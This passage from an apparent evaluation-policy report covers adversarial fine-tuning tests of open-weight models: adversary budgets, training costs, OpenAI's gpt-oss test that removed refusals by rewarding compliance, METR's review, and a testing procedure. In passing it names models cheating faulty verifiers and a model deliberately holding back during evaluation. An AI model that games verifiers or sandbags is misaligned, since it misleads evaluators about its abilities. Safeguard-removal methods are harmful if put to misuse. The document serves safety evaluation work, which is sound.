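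With enough effort, an adversary can also fix a faulty verifier. Xiaomi, for example, removed leftover solutions from its training environments, cut off access to outside networks and used another AI agent to look for remaining loopholes. It repeated this until the agent found none. In the final training run, fewer than 2% of attempts were confirmed cases of cheating.

Exploitation also matters less if the adversary can run a second, more accurate check. Someone who wants one fast GPU program can time the best candidates properly and discard any that aren't actually fast. Someone who trained on a simulated network, or on predictions about a chemical, may discover the exploitation only when the real attack or experiment fails. Evaluators who train a model against a faulty verifier may report a dangerous capability that the model doesn't have.

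### Laboratory work

Training directly on laboratory results would be very slow. Each attempt needs materials, equipment and someone to carry it out, and the result may take days or weeks. The result may also be hard to interpret, since a failed experiment doesn't show whether the plan was wrong or the person made a mistake. Running even a few hundred attempts would be a major research programme.

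An adversary could train against a software predictor instead, but this brings back the problem of a faulty verifier. Predictors are usually most reliable for cases similar to the data they were built from. Training would push the model towards whatever scores highest, including unusual cases where the predictor is wrong, so the adversary would still need a laboratory to find out which answers were correct.

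Some work in biology and chemistry takes place entirely on a computer and has answers that a program can check, so it needs separate assessment. An adversary can also use broad adversarial fine-tuning on questions with known answers, hoping to get better advice about laboratory work. This requires no experiments during training, so it remains possible even when training directly on the laboratory work is difficult.

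The objection to worrying about such advice is that practical difficulties, rather than a lack of information, hold most people back. Materials are hard to get, physical steps go wrong, and much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. If so, a user could still fail even if the model answered every question correctly.

The best evidence for this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The others could use the internet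 but no language models.

Of the 77 participants with access to language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. In this trial, access to models that do well on written biology tests did not make novices competent at laboratory work.

The models may still have helped, however. People with language models got further on average, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, although this difference could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent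 with anything from a modest drop in the success rate to more than a doubling.

Some of the failures came from bad advice rather than a lack of manual skill. On one of the more technical tasks, the models often gave wrong answers, and people who used them requested the right materials no more often than people who didn't. Better models might remove that obstacle, so the trial doesn't show how much of the bottleneck would remain with newer ones. It also used unmodified models from mid-2025, so it provides no direct evidence about models that an adversary has fine-tuned.

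Written tests suggest that the models' knowledge is less of a limit. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the best models scored within five percentage points of the estimated level of human experts on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. But a model can answer questions about tacit skill without giving its user that skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices also worked at a computer, answering questions or completing programming tasks. Such tests help show whether a model gives good advice, but they can't replace trials in which people have to act on it.

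The objection is also weaker for people who already have a laboratory and the training to use it. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That uncertainty is not evidence that the model would help them, but a trial with novices can't determine whether it would.

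On this evidence, the physical bottleneck is a strong reason to doubt that an adversary could train on a laboratory target the way researchers train on a GPU program. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk from a fine-tuned model that gives expert advice, especially to someone with experience. Evaluators should therefore use broad adversarial fine-tuning to assess most biological and chemical tasks, and consider training on the target only for parts that a computer can check reliably.

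### Persuasion

For persuasion, the answers depend on whether the adversary wants to influence one particular person or a large audience.

An adversary trying to persuade a particular person can't reset them between attempts. Someone who has become suspicious will remember the earlier conversation, and their real opinion may be hard to observe. The adversary could practise on a language model that plays that person. The simulation would be cheap to run and could be reset, but it would be an imperfect verifier, because training might find arguments that work only because of some quirk in the model and fail on the real person.

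Messaging a large audience is closer to making repeated attempts at the same task, because each new person is roughly similar to the last. The adversary can also count responses such as clicks or donations. But if one message in 1,000 gets a response, a batch of 512 messages has a 60% chance of getting none, which would leave the model with no training signal. Training would need a very large number of messages, giving a platform or the recipients more chances to notice. Clicks are also a poor measure of belief, so the model might learn to attract attention without changing anyone's mind.

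## How much compute to assume an adversary will spend

When a task allows training on the target, an evaluator has to decide how much training to run before giving up. The evaluator sets this limit by assuming a compute budget, which is the amount of computing an adversary will pay for. If the budget is too small, the test will miss things that a determined group could do, and if it is too large, the results will include things that no real adversary would pay to do. The right budget depends on who the adversary is, what a training run costs, how many targets they can try, and how long they can keep trying.

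### Who the adversary is

The American research organisation RAND published a widely used scale in 2024, in a report on protecting model weights from theft. It sorts attackers into five levels:

1. Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers.
2. Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups making low-priority or untargeted attacks.
3. Well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
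4. Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in operations of a kind that the top states can run more than 100 times a year.
5. The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations.

Zhang explains that at the second level of this scale, the attacker is one skilled person with a few weeks, their own equipment and up to $10,000. At the fifth level, the attacker is equivalent to about 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion.

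RAND's scale describes who could steal a model, but nobody has to steal an open-weight one. Google DeepMind reasons, in a safety policy that Zhang quotes, that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical or biological weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be capable of stealing the weights. This reasoning doesn't apply to an open-weight model, because these people can download the weights. An evaluator of an open-weight model can use RAND's levels to describe an adversary's resources, but can't dismiss the lower levels on the grounds that those adversaries would never get the model.

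Zhang describes adversaries by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The money tiers are based mostly on the costs of past attacks, in 2026 dollars. The last column below shows how many training runs each tier would cover at $500 each, the cost of TTT-Discover.

| Tier | Money | A past operation in this tier | Runs at $500 |
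|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British MP in 2010, at most $75 | 1 |
| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted train bombings in Germany in 2006 | 2 to 100 |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | September 11 attacks, about $900,000 | 100 to 2,000 |
| High | $1 million to $10 million | Campaigns by the Conti ransomware group | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| Substantial | Over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, about $69 million | Over 20,000 |

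Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fell in the two lowest tiers. Even so, $50,000 would pay for 100 runs.

Skill and time can also limit an adversary. One of Zhang's two example profiles is a criminal group of five people with between $50,000 and $1 million, enough for hundreds of runs. But they want to finish within a week, and they rank one skill tier below people who can change a model's weights. The other is a radicalised graduate researcher who has months to spend and knows the science, but has under $1,000 and little experience with AI. On their own, neither could do much training on a target. An evaluator who specifies only a budget leaves out skill and time, which may matter more.

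Tse and colleagues divide actors into four types. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and don't change the weights. Skilled developers can train adapters on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, money, compute and private data comparable to a model developer's. An open release reaches all four, and the developer can't exclude any of them, so the evaluator has to plan for the well-resourced ones.

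### What company policies and the EU code require

By April 2026, twelve developers had published policies on severe risks from their models. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in them. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia gave none. Microsoft referred to a "low-skilled actor" and Meta to "a group with extensive resources", but an evaluator can't work out how much to spend from either phrase. Magic, which builds coding models, was the most specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with "3 months and $1m in compute". Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no such descriptions, although their models are the ones that adversaries can train.

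A vague description of the adversary lets the evaluator choose almost any test. Zhang asks whether five or 100 is closer to the number of attempts an adversary can make. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 5% with five attempts and 63% with 100.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta accept that elicitation should match what an adversary could do. Microsoft writes that the resources an evaluator uses "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors". OpenAI aims "to approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Meta wants to model competent adversaries and consider the money and compute they could get. These commitments give no amounts, so an outsider can't check whether a test met them.

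The European Union has a similar requirement. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks from the most powerful models, currently those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors. Its examples of what developers might adapt include fine-tuning and the compute used on each task.

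This wording supports adversarial fine-tuning but doesn't settle how much to do. The practices the Institute found in company reports include flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, results over five attempts. A single TTT-Discover run makes about 5,000 times as many attempts.

California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have held the developer of a very large model responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million. In effect, the developer would have had to consider anyone spending less than that. By a standard approximation, a TTT-Discover run on gpt-oss-120b takes about 2 × 10^19 calculations, less than a millionth of the bill's compute threshold.

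*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., December 2023) reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. It estimated that most of these raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in the original training compute would have, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Those estimates are for general benchmarks, and training on one target is narrower and can cost even less.

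### What one training run costs

An evaluator can estimate the cost of training on one target as

cost = steps × attempts per step × tokens per attempt × price per token + environment + staff + failed runs

The first four terms give the cost of running and training the model. TTT-Discover used 50 steps of 512 attempts each, or 25,600 attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assumed that an average attempt had 3,000 tokens of prompt and 16,000 tokens written by the model, which gives a total of about 486 million tokens. The whole run cost $500, or about $1 per million tokens.

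This is an average of three prices. Tinker, the service they used, charges separately for reading the prompt, writing the answer, and training on both. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed these prices as $0.33, $0.84 and $0.737 per million tokens for gpt-oss-120b in late 2026. At those rates, without discounts for repeated prompts, the same run would cost about $730.

Current open-weight models are much larger than gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the cost of 25,600 attempts of the same length on three of them, again at Tinker's late-2026 prices.

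| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5 billion | $730 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | $3,900 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $12,400 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $26,300 |

The price mostly follows the third column, because these models use only some of their parameters for each token. Tinker offers the three larger models only in versions that handle very long texts, which cost more to train, so another supplier might charge less for short attempts. A stronger model might also need fewer attempts. Even at these prices, a run on the largest model costs less than many cars and falls in Zhang's second-lowest money tier.

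The cost rises in proportion to the length of each attempt. An agent that explores a computer network may need far more than 19,000 tokens per attempt. If attempts were ten times as long, the run on GLM-5.3 would cost about $124,000.

Adversaries with their own working set-up can pay less than Tinker charges. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a rented GPU cost about $0.09 per million tokens, when Tinker charged $0.40. Huynh's company, Beam, rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in that comparison. Huynh also writes that Tinker is cheaper for short, interrupted experiments, because users don't pay for idle machines, and for very large models that need many GPUs.

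Running a model oneself can cost much less than paying a provider to run it. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that running a trillion-parameter open model on Nvidia's GB200 system costs between $0.06 and $0.70 per million tokens, depending on how quickly each user needs an answer. Someone making thousands of attempts can accept slow answers and pay the lower price. These figures exclude training and assume that the operator keeps the expensive hardware busy.

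The environment is everything that the model's attempts act on, such as the computer that runs its code. Together AI's *Pricing* lists $0.03 for an hour-long session in which a model can run code. At one session per attempt, 25,600 attempts cost about $770, slightly more than training gpt-oss-120b on them. An adversary could save money by using each session for several attempts.

A copy of a computer network costs more. If each attempt needs four virtual machines for an hour, each with four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, the attempt costs about $1.19 at Together AI's rates, or $30,000 for the whole run. The environment would then cost more than twice as much as the training on GLM-5.3, so an evaluator who counts only tokens would badly underestimate the total cost.

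Staff and failed runs are harder to price. The published cost of a successful experiment usually leaves out the weeks researchers spent finding the right settings. Suppose two engineers work for a month at $100 an hour and need three runs on GLM-5.3 with the four-machine network to get one that is set up properly. Their time costs $32,000 and the three runs cost about $128,000. The total for one target is about $160,000, or 320 times the $500 that TTT-Discover cost. A group with $1 million could afford about six such targets.

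### Spending on attempts without training

An adversary can also use the compute to let the untrained model make longer attempts. Zhang cites a 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, that agents succeeded more often in cyber tests when they were allowed more tokens. Zhang concludes that earlier evaluations systematically underestimated what an adversary could do with a model's help because their token budgets were small.

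Tokens are cheap compared with what success might be worth to an attacker. At Together AI's price of $4.40 per million, GLM-5.3 could write ten million tokens on one attempt for $44, although repeatedly rereading its own work would add to the cost. An evaluator who stops each attempt early to save a few dollars may record a zero that is due more to the token limit than to the model's lack of ability. It makes sense to raise the limit before paying for training, because doing so is simpler and because evaluators would otherwise credit training with successes that the untrained model could have achieved under a higher limit.

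### How many targets the adversary can try

Some adversaries want one particular target. Others, like many ransomware groups, will take any victim who can pay, so they can spread their budget over many targets and need only some of the runs to work.

Suppose that an evaluator picks 40 targets at random, trains the model on each at a cost of $500, and sees no success. The total bill is $20,000. Treating each target as one trial, the upper bound on the success rate is the same as for 40 failed attempts:

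1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

At that rate, an adversary who spends $500 on each target would succeed on about one in 14, at an average cost of about $7,000 per success ($500 / 0.072). The test therefore doesn't rule out that an adversary with $1 million could train on 2,000 targets and succeed on about 144 of them.

There is a simple rule behind this. If the evaluator trains on n targets at a cost of c each and all of them fail, the bound on the success rate is about 3/n. The lowest average cost per success that fits the result is then

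c ÷ (3/n) = n × c / 3

If every run fails, the evaluator can rule out successes that would cost an adversary less than about a third of what the evaluator spent on the runs. Ruling out successes at $1 million each would take about $3 million of failed runs, whatever the price of each run. With GLM-5.3 at $12,400 a run, 40 failures would cost about $500,000 and rule out successes cheaper than about $170,000 each. These figures exclude the environment and staff, which would raise costs for both the evaluator and the adversary.

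The calculation depends on the evaluator drawing targets at random from the same pool that the adversary would choose from. Evaluators tend to use targets that they can easily copy and check. If those are harder than the adversary's targets, the adversary could need less compute per success than the calculation suggests. An adversary may also recognise the easier targets in advance, or stop a run that is making no progress, which would reduce the compute further.

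It also assumes that the results are independent. If the 40 targets are eight groups of five similar ones, and the model always succeeds or fails on a whole group together, the evaluator has only eight independent trials. The upper bound on the success rate then rises to 31%, and the lowest cost per success consistent with the results falls from $7,000 to $1,600.

An average over 40 other targets is not very informative about an adversary who cares about only one, because success rates can vary widely between targets. To estimate the adversary's chance of success, the evaluator would have to train on that target, or on a close copy, with as much compute as the adversary would use.

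The evaluator must also choose between many short runs and a few long ones. The same $20,000 would pay for four targets at $5,000 each. Four failures would leave open a success rate of up to 53%, though each failure would follow a much longer effort. Short runs can miss a late success, such as the jump after about 450 steps in the Manufactoria experiments. A sensible compromise is to run many targets briefly, then continue with those where the reward is still rising, plus a few picked at random to check that the others have stalled.

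### What changes after the release

Adversaries can keep the weights for as long as they like. Zhang cites 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, in which about one in five groups planned for ten days or less and 98% finished within three years. Some people who misuse a model may start planning years after its release, so the evaluator has to consider the prices and methods available then.

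GPU rental prices have not fallen steadily recently. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked posted prices from 75 providers. For GPUs released between 2020 and 2023, a group that includes the H100, the median rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For the newest chips it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, and for the oldest it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of each movement may reflect changes in which chips were listed. Newer chips also do more work per hour, so a higher hourly price does not necessarily make a training run more expensive.

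Individual companies also raised their prices. IntuitionLabs reports that Runpod's price for a rented H100 rose from $3.29 an hour in August 2026 to $3.99 in October, and that Amazon's price for reserved H100s rose from $5.19 to $5.97. Tinker raised its prices in July. A TTT-Discover run on gpt-oss-120b would have cost about $450 at the old rates in Huynh's article, compared with $730 at the new ones. Large amounts of compute could also be hard to get at any price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes the difficulty of renting a cluster.

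Better methods have cut costs more than changes in hardware prices have. Liu and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, the frozen model with written notes needed 83–85% less computation than training did, roughly a sixfold saving. If the same saving applied to a harmful task, and GPU prices rose by another 19% as they did for the 2020–2023 chips, $1 million would later buy what costs about $5 million now. An evaluator could allow for this by testing at $5 million. This estimate rests on one comparison on one kind of problem, and there is no good measurement of how quickly methods improve on the tasks that evaluators worry about.

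Adversaries can also share the cost. After broad adversarial fine-tuning, a group can publish the resulting model, just as others republish models with their safeguards removed. If one group spends $1 million and 1,000 others use its model, the training costs about $1,000 per user, and the others need no skill in machine learning. Adapters are easy to share because Tinker exports them in a standard format that other software can run.

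Sharing matters less for training on a single target. A model trained on one GPU program may be useless for anything else, and a model trained on one company's network likely is too. The group could still share the successful attempt if others could use it. The evaluator should therefore base the budget for broad fine-tuning on the strongest actor who might publish the result, and the budget for a single target on the actors who want that target.

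### Objections to assuming a large budget

One objection is that most adversaries lack the engineers and data to spend such a budget well. This is largely true for the biggest models, which only well-resourced groups can easily fine-tune. Zhang allows direct changes to the weights only for the top two of five skill tiers. Broad fine-tuning also needs a large set of good training problems, and collecting those in a dangerous field takes expertise.

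But training on the target needs much less data, because the model's own attempts supply it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues published their code and used almost the same settings for every problem, so a newcomer would have less to work out than they did. A hosted service also coordinates the many GPUs, although its operator can refuse or report a customer. The remaining difficulty is building a good verifier and a realistic copy of the target. Evaluators budgeting for a low-skilled group should therefore include many failed runs and assume the group uses public methods, but they should not assume that it can't train at all.

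A related objection is that evaluators have better tools than adversaries. A developer testing its own model has the original training code, large clusters and people who know the model well, so it may achieve with $100,000 what would cost an adversary several times as much. If so, the evaluator can spend less than the assumed adversary would.

This discount is reasonable when the evaluator has tried hard, but it is easy to make it too large. An evaluation team may have a few weeks to cover several dangerous fields, whereas an adversary can spend a year on one target. A state may also have data about that target that no developer has. Zhang suggests that companies should budget for these tests as seriously as they do for their own security, and mentions that in 2021 Microsoft committed $20 billion to cybersecurity over five years.

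The objection that any model would fail against an unlimited budget is a good reason to set a ceiling. With enough money, an adversary could hire experts, generate huge amounts of training data or build a new model, and the released weights would hardly matter. Zhang's tier above $10 million already includes groups that can train a frontier model from scratch. An attack that needs that much spending to succeed provides little information about the model under test.

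There is no single correct ceiling below that. OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget when it tested gpt-oss, which falls in Zhang's high tier. An evaluator can record what the model achieves at several budgets, such as $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million, and state which actor each one represents. If the model first succeeds at $50,000, small criminal groups could afford to do the same. If it still fails at $1 million, the result covers most terrorist groups on record, but not a state or a large ransomware gang.

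## How to run an adversarial training test before release

OpenAI ran the fullest published test of this kind on gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model in August 2025. It trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in two fields, measured the result and let outside experts criticise the method. It did not train the model on any of the tasks it used for the final measurement, so an evaluator who wants to know what an adversary could achieve on one target would also have to train the model on that target.

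### The assumed adversary and the biology results

OpenAI assumed an adversary who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect training data in a dangerous field, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. To imitate this adversary, OpenAI used the system it uses to train its own reasoning models, so its researchers probably had better tools than most real adversaries would.

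The first step was to remove the model's refusals. An extra round of reinforcement learning rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests, and the refusal rate fell to almost zero. With a little tuning, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned. They also trained it on biology questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They compared the trained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

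The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests, on which the trained model did about as well as o3 on average.

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web search. The released model scored zero on one test with long written answers because it refused the questions, so an evaluator who tested only that version would have learned nothing about its knowledge. OpenAI also had many copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this did not raise scores further.

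### The cybersecurity results

OpenAI trained a second version of the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, some at high-school or university level and others with no stated level. The researchers used the Cybench puzzles to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which it had to carry out a whole operation in several steps.

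After training, the model's score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts that score three percentage points below o3's. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that hints led to some successes, but the model card reports none even with hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews these tests, concluded that the trained model did not reach the High level in either field.

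The zero scores on the cyber ranges are weaker evidence than they look. The model card gives 30 trials for each evaluation. If that means 30 attempts at each range, 30 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 9.5% on that range. OpenAI's main measure for the ranges was the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, which could then be as high as 70%.

OpenAI's explanations for the small gain are plausible. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Web search helped little because the trained model did not try it in 74% of attempts and found something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on promising approaches too soon. The model had already received a lot of training as an agent, so OpenAI did not expect a little more to change much. The researchers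 also tried training the model to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and having it choose the best of several next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

More attempts were a more promising route. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set, using the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate on one attempt, and α accounts for repeated attempts that fail in similar ways. Setting α = 1 gives the usual formula for independent attempts, while a smaller α means each further attempt adds less to the overall chance of success.

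The estimate is very sensitive to α. If p is 20%, reaching 75% takes the equivalent of 6.2 independent attempts, which corresponds to 367 real attempts when α is about 0.31. It would take about 185 real attempts if α were 0.35, and about 1,500 if α were 0.25. OpenAI calls the estimate naive. It is also an average over the whole set, so it does not show how many attempts a particular challenge would take.

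OpenAI notes that someone working offline, such as by searching public source code for flaws, may be able to make hundreds of attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### Why the results don't cover training on the target

OpenAI kept the professional challenges out of the training data to test whether the model had become better at security in general. If it had trained on them, a higher score might have meant only that the model had learned those particular solutions. But an adversary with one target only needs the model to learn the solution for that target. The results therefore cover broad adversarial fine-tuning, and don't show what would have happened if OpenAI had trained the model on one professional challenge or cyber range until it succeeded or the money ran out.

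Yuksekgonul and colleagues set records with the same model, which shows that a small gain from broad training does not limit the gain from training on one problem. These records are not evidence that gpt-oss is dangerous, because the problems were harmless, the reward measured progress continuously, and the untrained model could already produce valid solutions. On the cyber ranges, the model had no successes to build on, and nobody has shown that it could learn to succeed.

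Broad training can also achieve more than it did in OpenAI's test. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvements come from later training. It more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A developer has more data and computing than most adversaries, and the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from that practice. Still, the result is a reason not to treat OpenAI's small gain as typical.

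OpenAI lists several limitations. The training data were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The agent had only basic tools. The researchers also did not try training the model on the biology texts they had filtered out of its original training data, which might have helped more than reinforcement learning did.

### METR's review

METR reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of which it marked as highly urgent. It considers that OpenAI carried out five of the six:

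- OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures that had overestimated performance, and reran every model on it.
- It added training exercises that resembled ProtocolQA.
- It showed how scores changed when the model used more computing on each question.
- It stated what computing, skill and data it assumed the adversary to have.
- It separated failures caused by refusals from failures of ability.

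The sixth request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and METR counts it as only partly met. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement and that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell which result would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same across models. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could update them regularly if they show the new values to the public or to outside reviewers before testing.

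OpenAI says that it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's summary add up to eight, including five of the seven on elicitation and only two of the six on additional evaluations. OpenAI received 22 recommendations in total from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and acted on 11. The recommendations it declined include an urgent one to have the model choose the best of several options in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little benefit from doing it in the rest.

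The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR read transcripts from an earlier trial on o4-mini, a closed model, not from gpt-oss. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

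### Later tests by other developers

Casper and colleagues looked for similar tests of other frontier open-weight models and found none. At least one developer has since published something closer. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, the company behind Tinker, released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The company concluded that these versions offered no help beyond what existing open-weight models already gave.

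This test was less demanding than OpenAI's. Removing refusals shows what a model can already do, but Thinking Machines describes no further training to improve the model in biology or cybersecurity. It also published its conclusion without the scores, so readers can't tell how close the models came to any threshold.

Meta left adversarial training out of its tests of Code World Model, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that Meta assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is hard to defend because experts can download the weights too, and hosted training services have reduced the expertise that fine-tuning requires. Meta acknowledges that a fuller test would include adversarial fine-tuning and plans to add it in future reports.

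Adversarial training could also have helped to explain some of the zero scores in Meta's results. Code World Model and three other open-weight models each had ten attempts at breaking into ten practice machines. None fully succeeded on any machine, although on average they completed between 41% and 54% of the intermediate steps. When a model failed a step, Meta gave it the correct result and let it attempt the next one. The results show that the models had many of the necessary skills, but Meta didn't test whether training could have supplied the rest.

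The British government institute AISI reported in July 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. Its American counterpart, CAISI, measured how well GLM-5.2 could turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's cyber scores from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current open-weight models can do. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that, shortly before Kimi K3's weights became public, the two institutes found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations.

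Researchers have also used adversarial fine-tuning to test particular safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models stay ignorant of dangerous biology when developers filter it out of the original training data. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning. CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, however, reports that researchers recovered some of the filtered knowledge from models trained on DNA and protein sequences rather than text. Both projects tested whether a safeguard lasts, which is a narrower question than how capable an adversary could make the model.

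### A procedure for testing single targets

No source proposes the whole of the following procedure. It is a synthesis of OpenAI's test, METR's review and experiments on harmless problems:

1. Sample the targets.
2. Remove the model's refusals.
3. Measure the frozen model with as much compute as the trained one will get.
4. Train a separate copy of the model on each target.
5. Where every attempt fails, add partial credit or easier versions of the task.
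6. Check for false successes.
7. Plot success against compute.
8. Extrapolate to the adversary's budget.
9. Report the results, including the failed runs.

An evaluator can rehearse all of this on harmless tasks, such as programming puzzles, before using it on dangerous ones.

### Choosing targets and removing refusals

The evaluator first lists the tasks the assumed adversary might attempt and sets aside those that don't allow training on the target. A random sample is better than a hand-picked one, because the results can then bound the success rate for all the remaining tasks. If all the targets come from one public benchmark, the sample is probably too narrow.

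Two kinds of control are useful. The first is a few tasks that the frozen model solves on perhaps 1–5% of attempts. If training doesn't raise those rates, the set-up is probably faulty, and zeros on other tasks are weak evidence that the model can't learn them. The second is a few tasks that have no solution. If the verifier accepts an answer to one of these, the verifier is wrong. The evaluator should also confirm that the verifier accepts a correct solution to each real target, where one exists, because otherwise the model could solve the task and still score zero.

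Rewarding the model for complying, as OpenAI does, is a reasonable way to remove refusals. The evaluator should then rerun a few general tests, because careless training can damage the model and make it look less capable than it is. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice about a security challenge without carrying out the steps. A simple count of refusals would miss these "soft refusals", as Meta calls them, so the evaluator should also read the transcripts. A model might also deliberately hold back during such training, in which case its failures would be weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

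### Comparing the frozen model with the trained one

Giving both models the same number of attempts is not quite a fair comparison, because training makes each attempt more expensive. At Tinker's late-2026 prices, the $730 run on gpt-oss-120b includes about $360 for updating the weights. For $730, the frozen model could make about 50,000 attempts instead of 25,600.

The evaluator should use part of this budget for independent attempts by the frozen model and part for attempts that build on its earlier ones, since this reuse accounted for much of the improvement on GPU programs and mathematics. If the frozen model solves the target, the evaluator can record how much of the budget it used and may not need to train on that target.

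Time limits can also distort the comparison. Meta stopped each cyber attempt after 15 minutes because it had seen that almost all successes came well before then. This is a sensible way to choose a limit, but the evaluator should recheck the limit for each new model. If attempts are still succeeding shortly before the cutoff, the limit is too short.

The evaluator trains a new adapter for each target, starting from the version without refusals. The algorithm should favour the best attempts over a good average, since the adversary needs only one success. The evaluator can use the controls to choose the learning rate and other settings. Saving the weights regularly and testing several saved versions also helps, because success sometimes peaks early and then declines.

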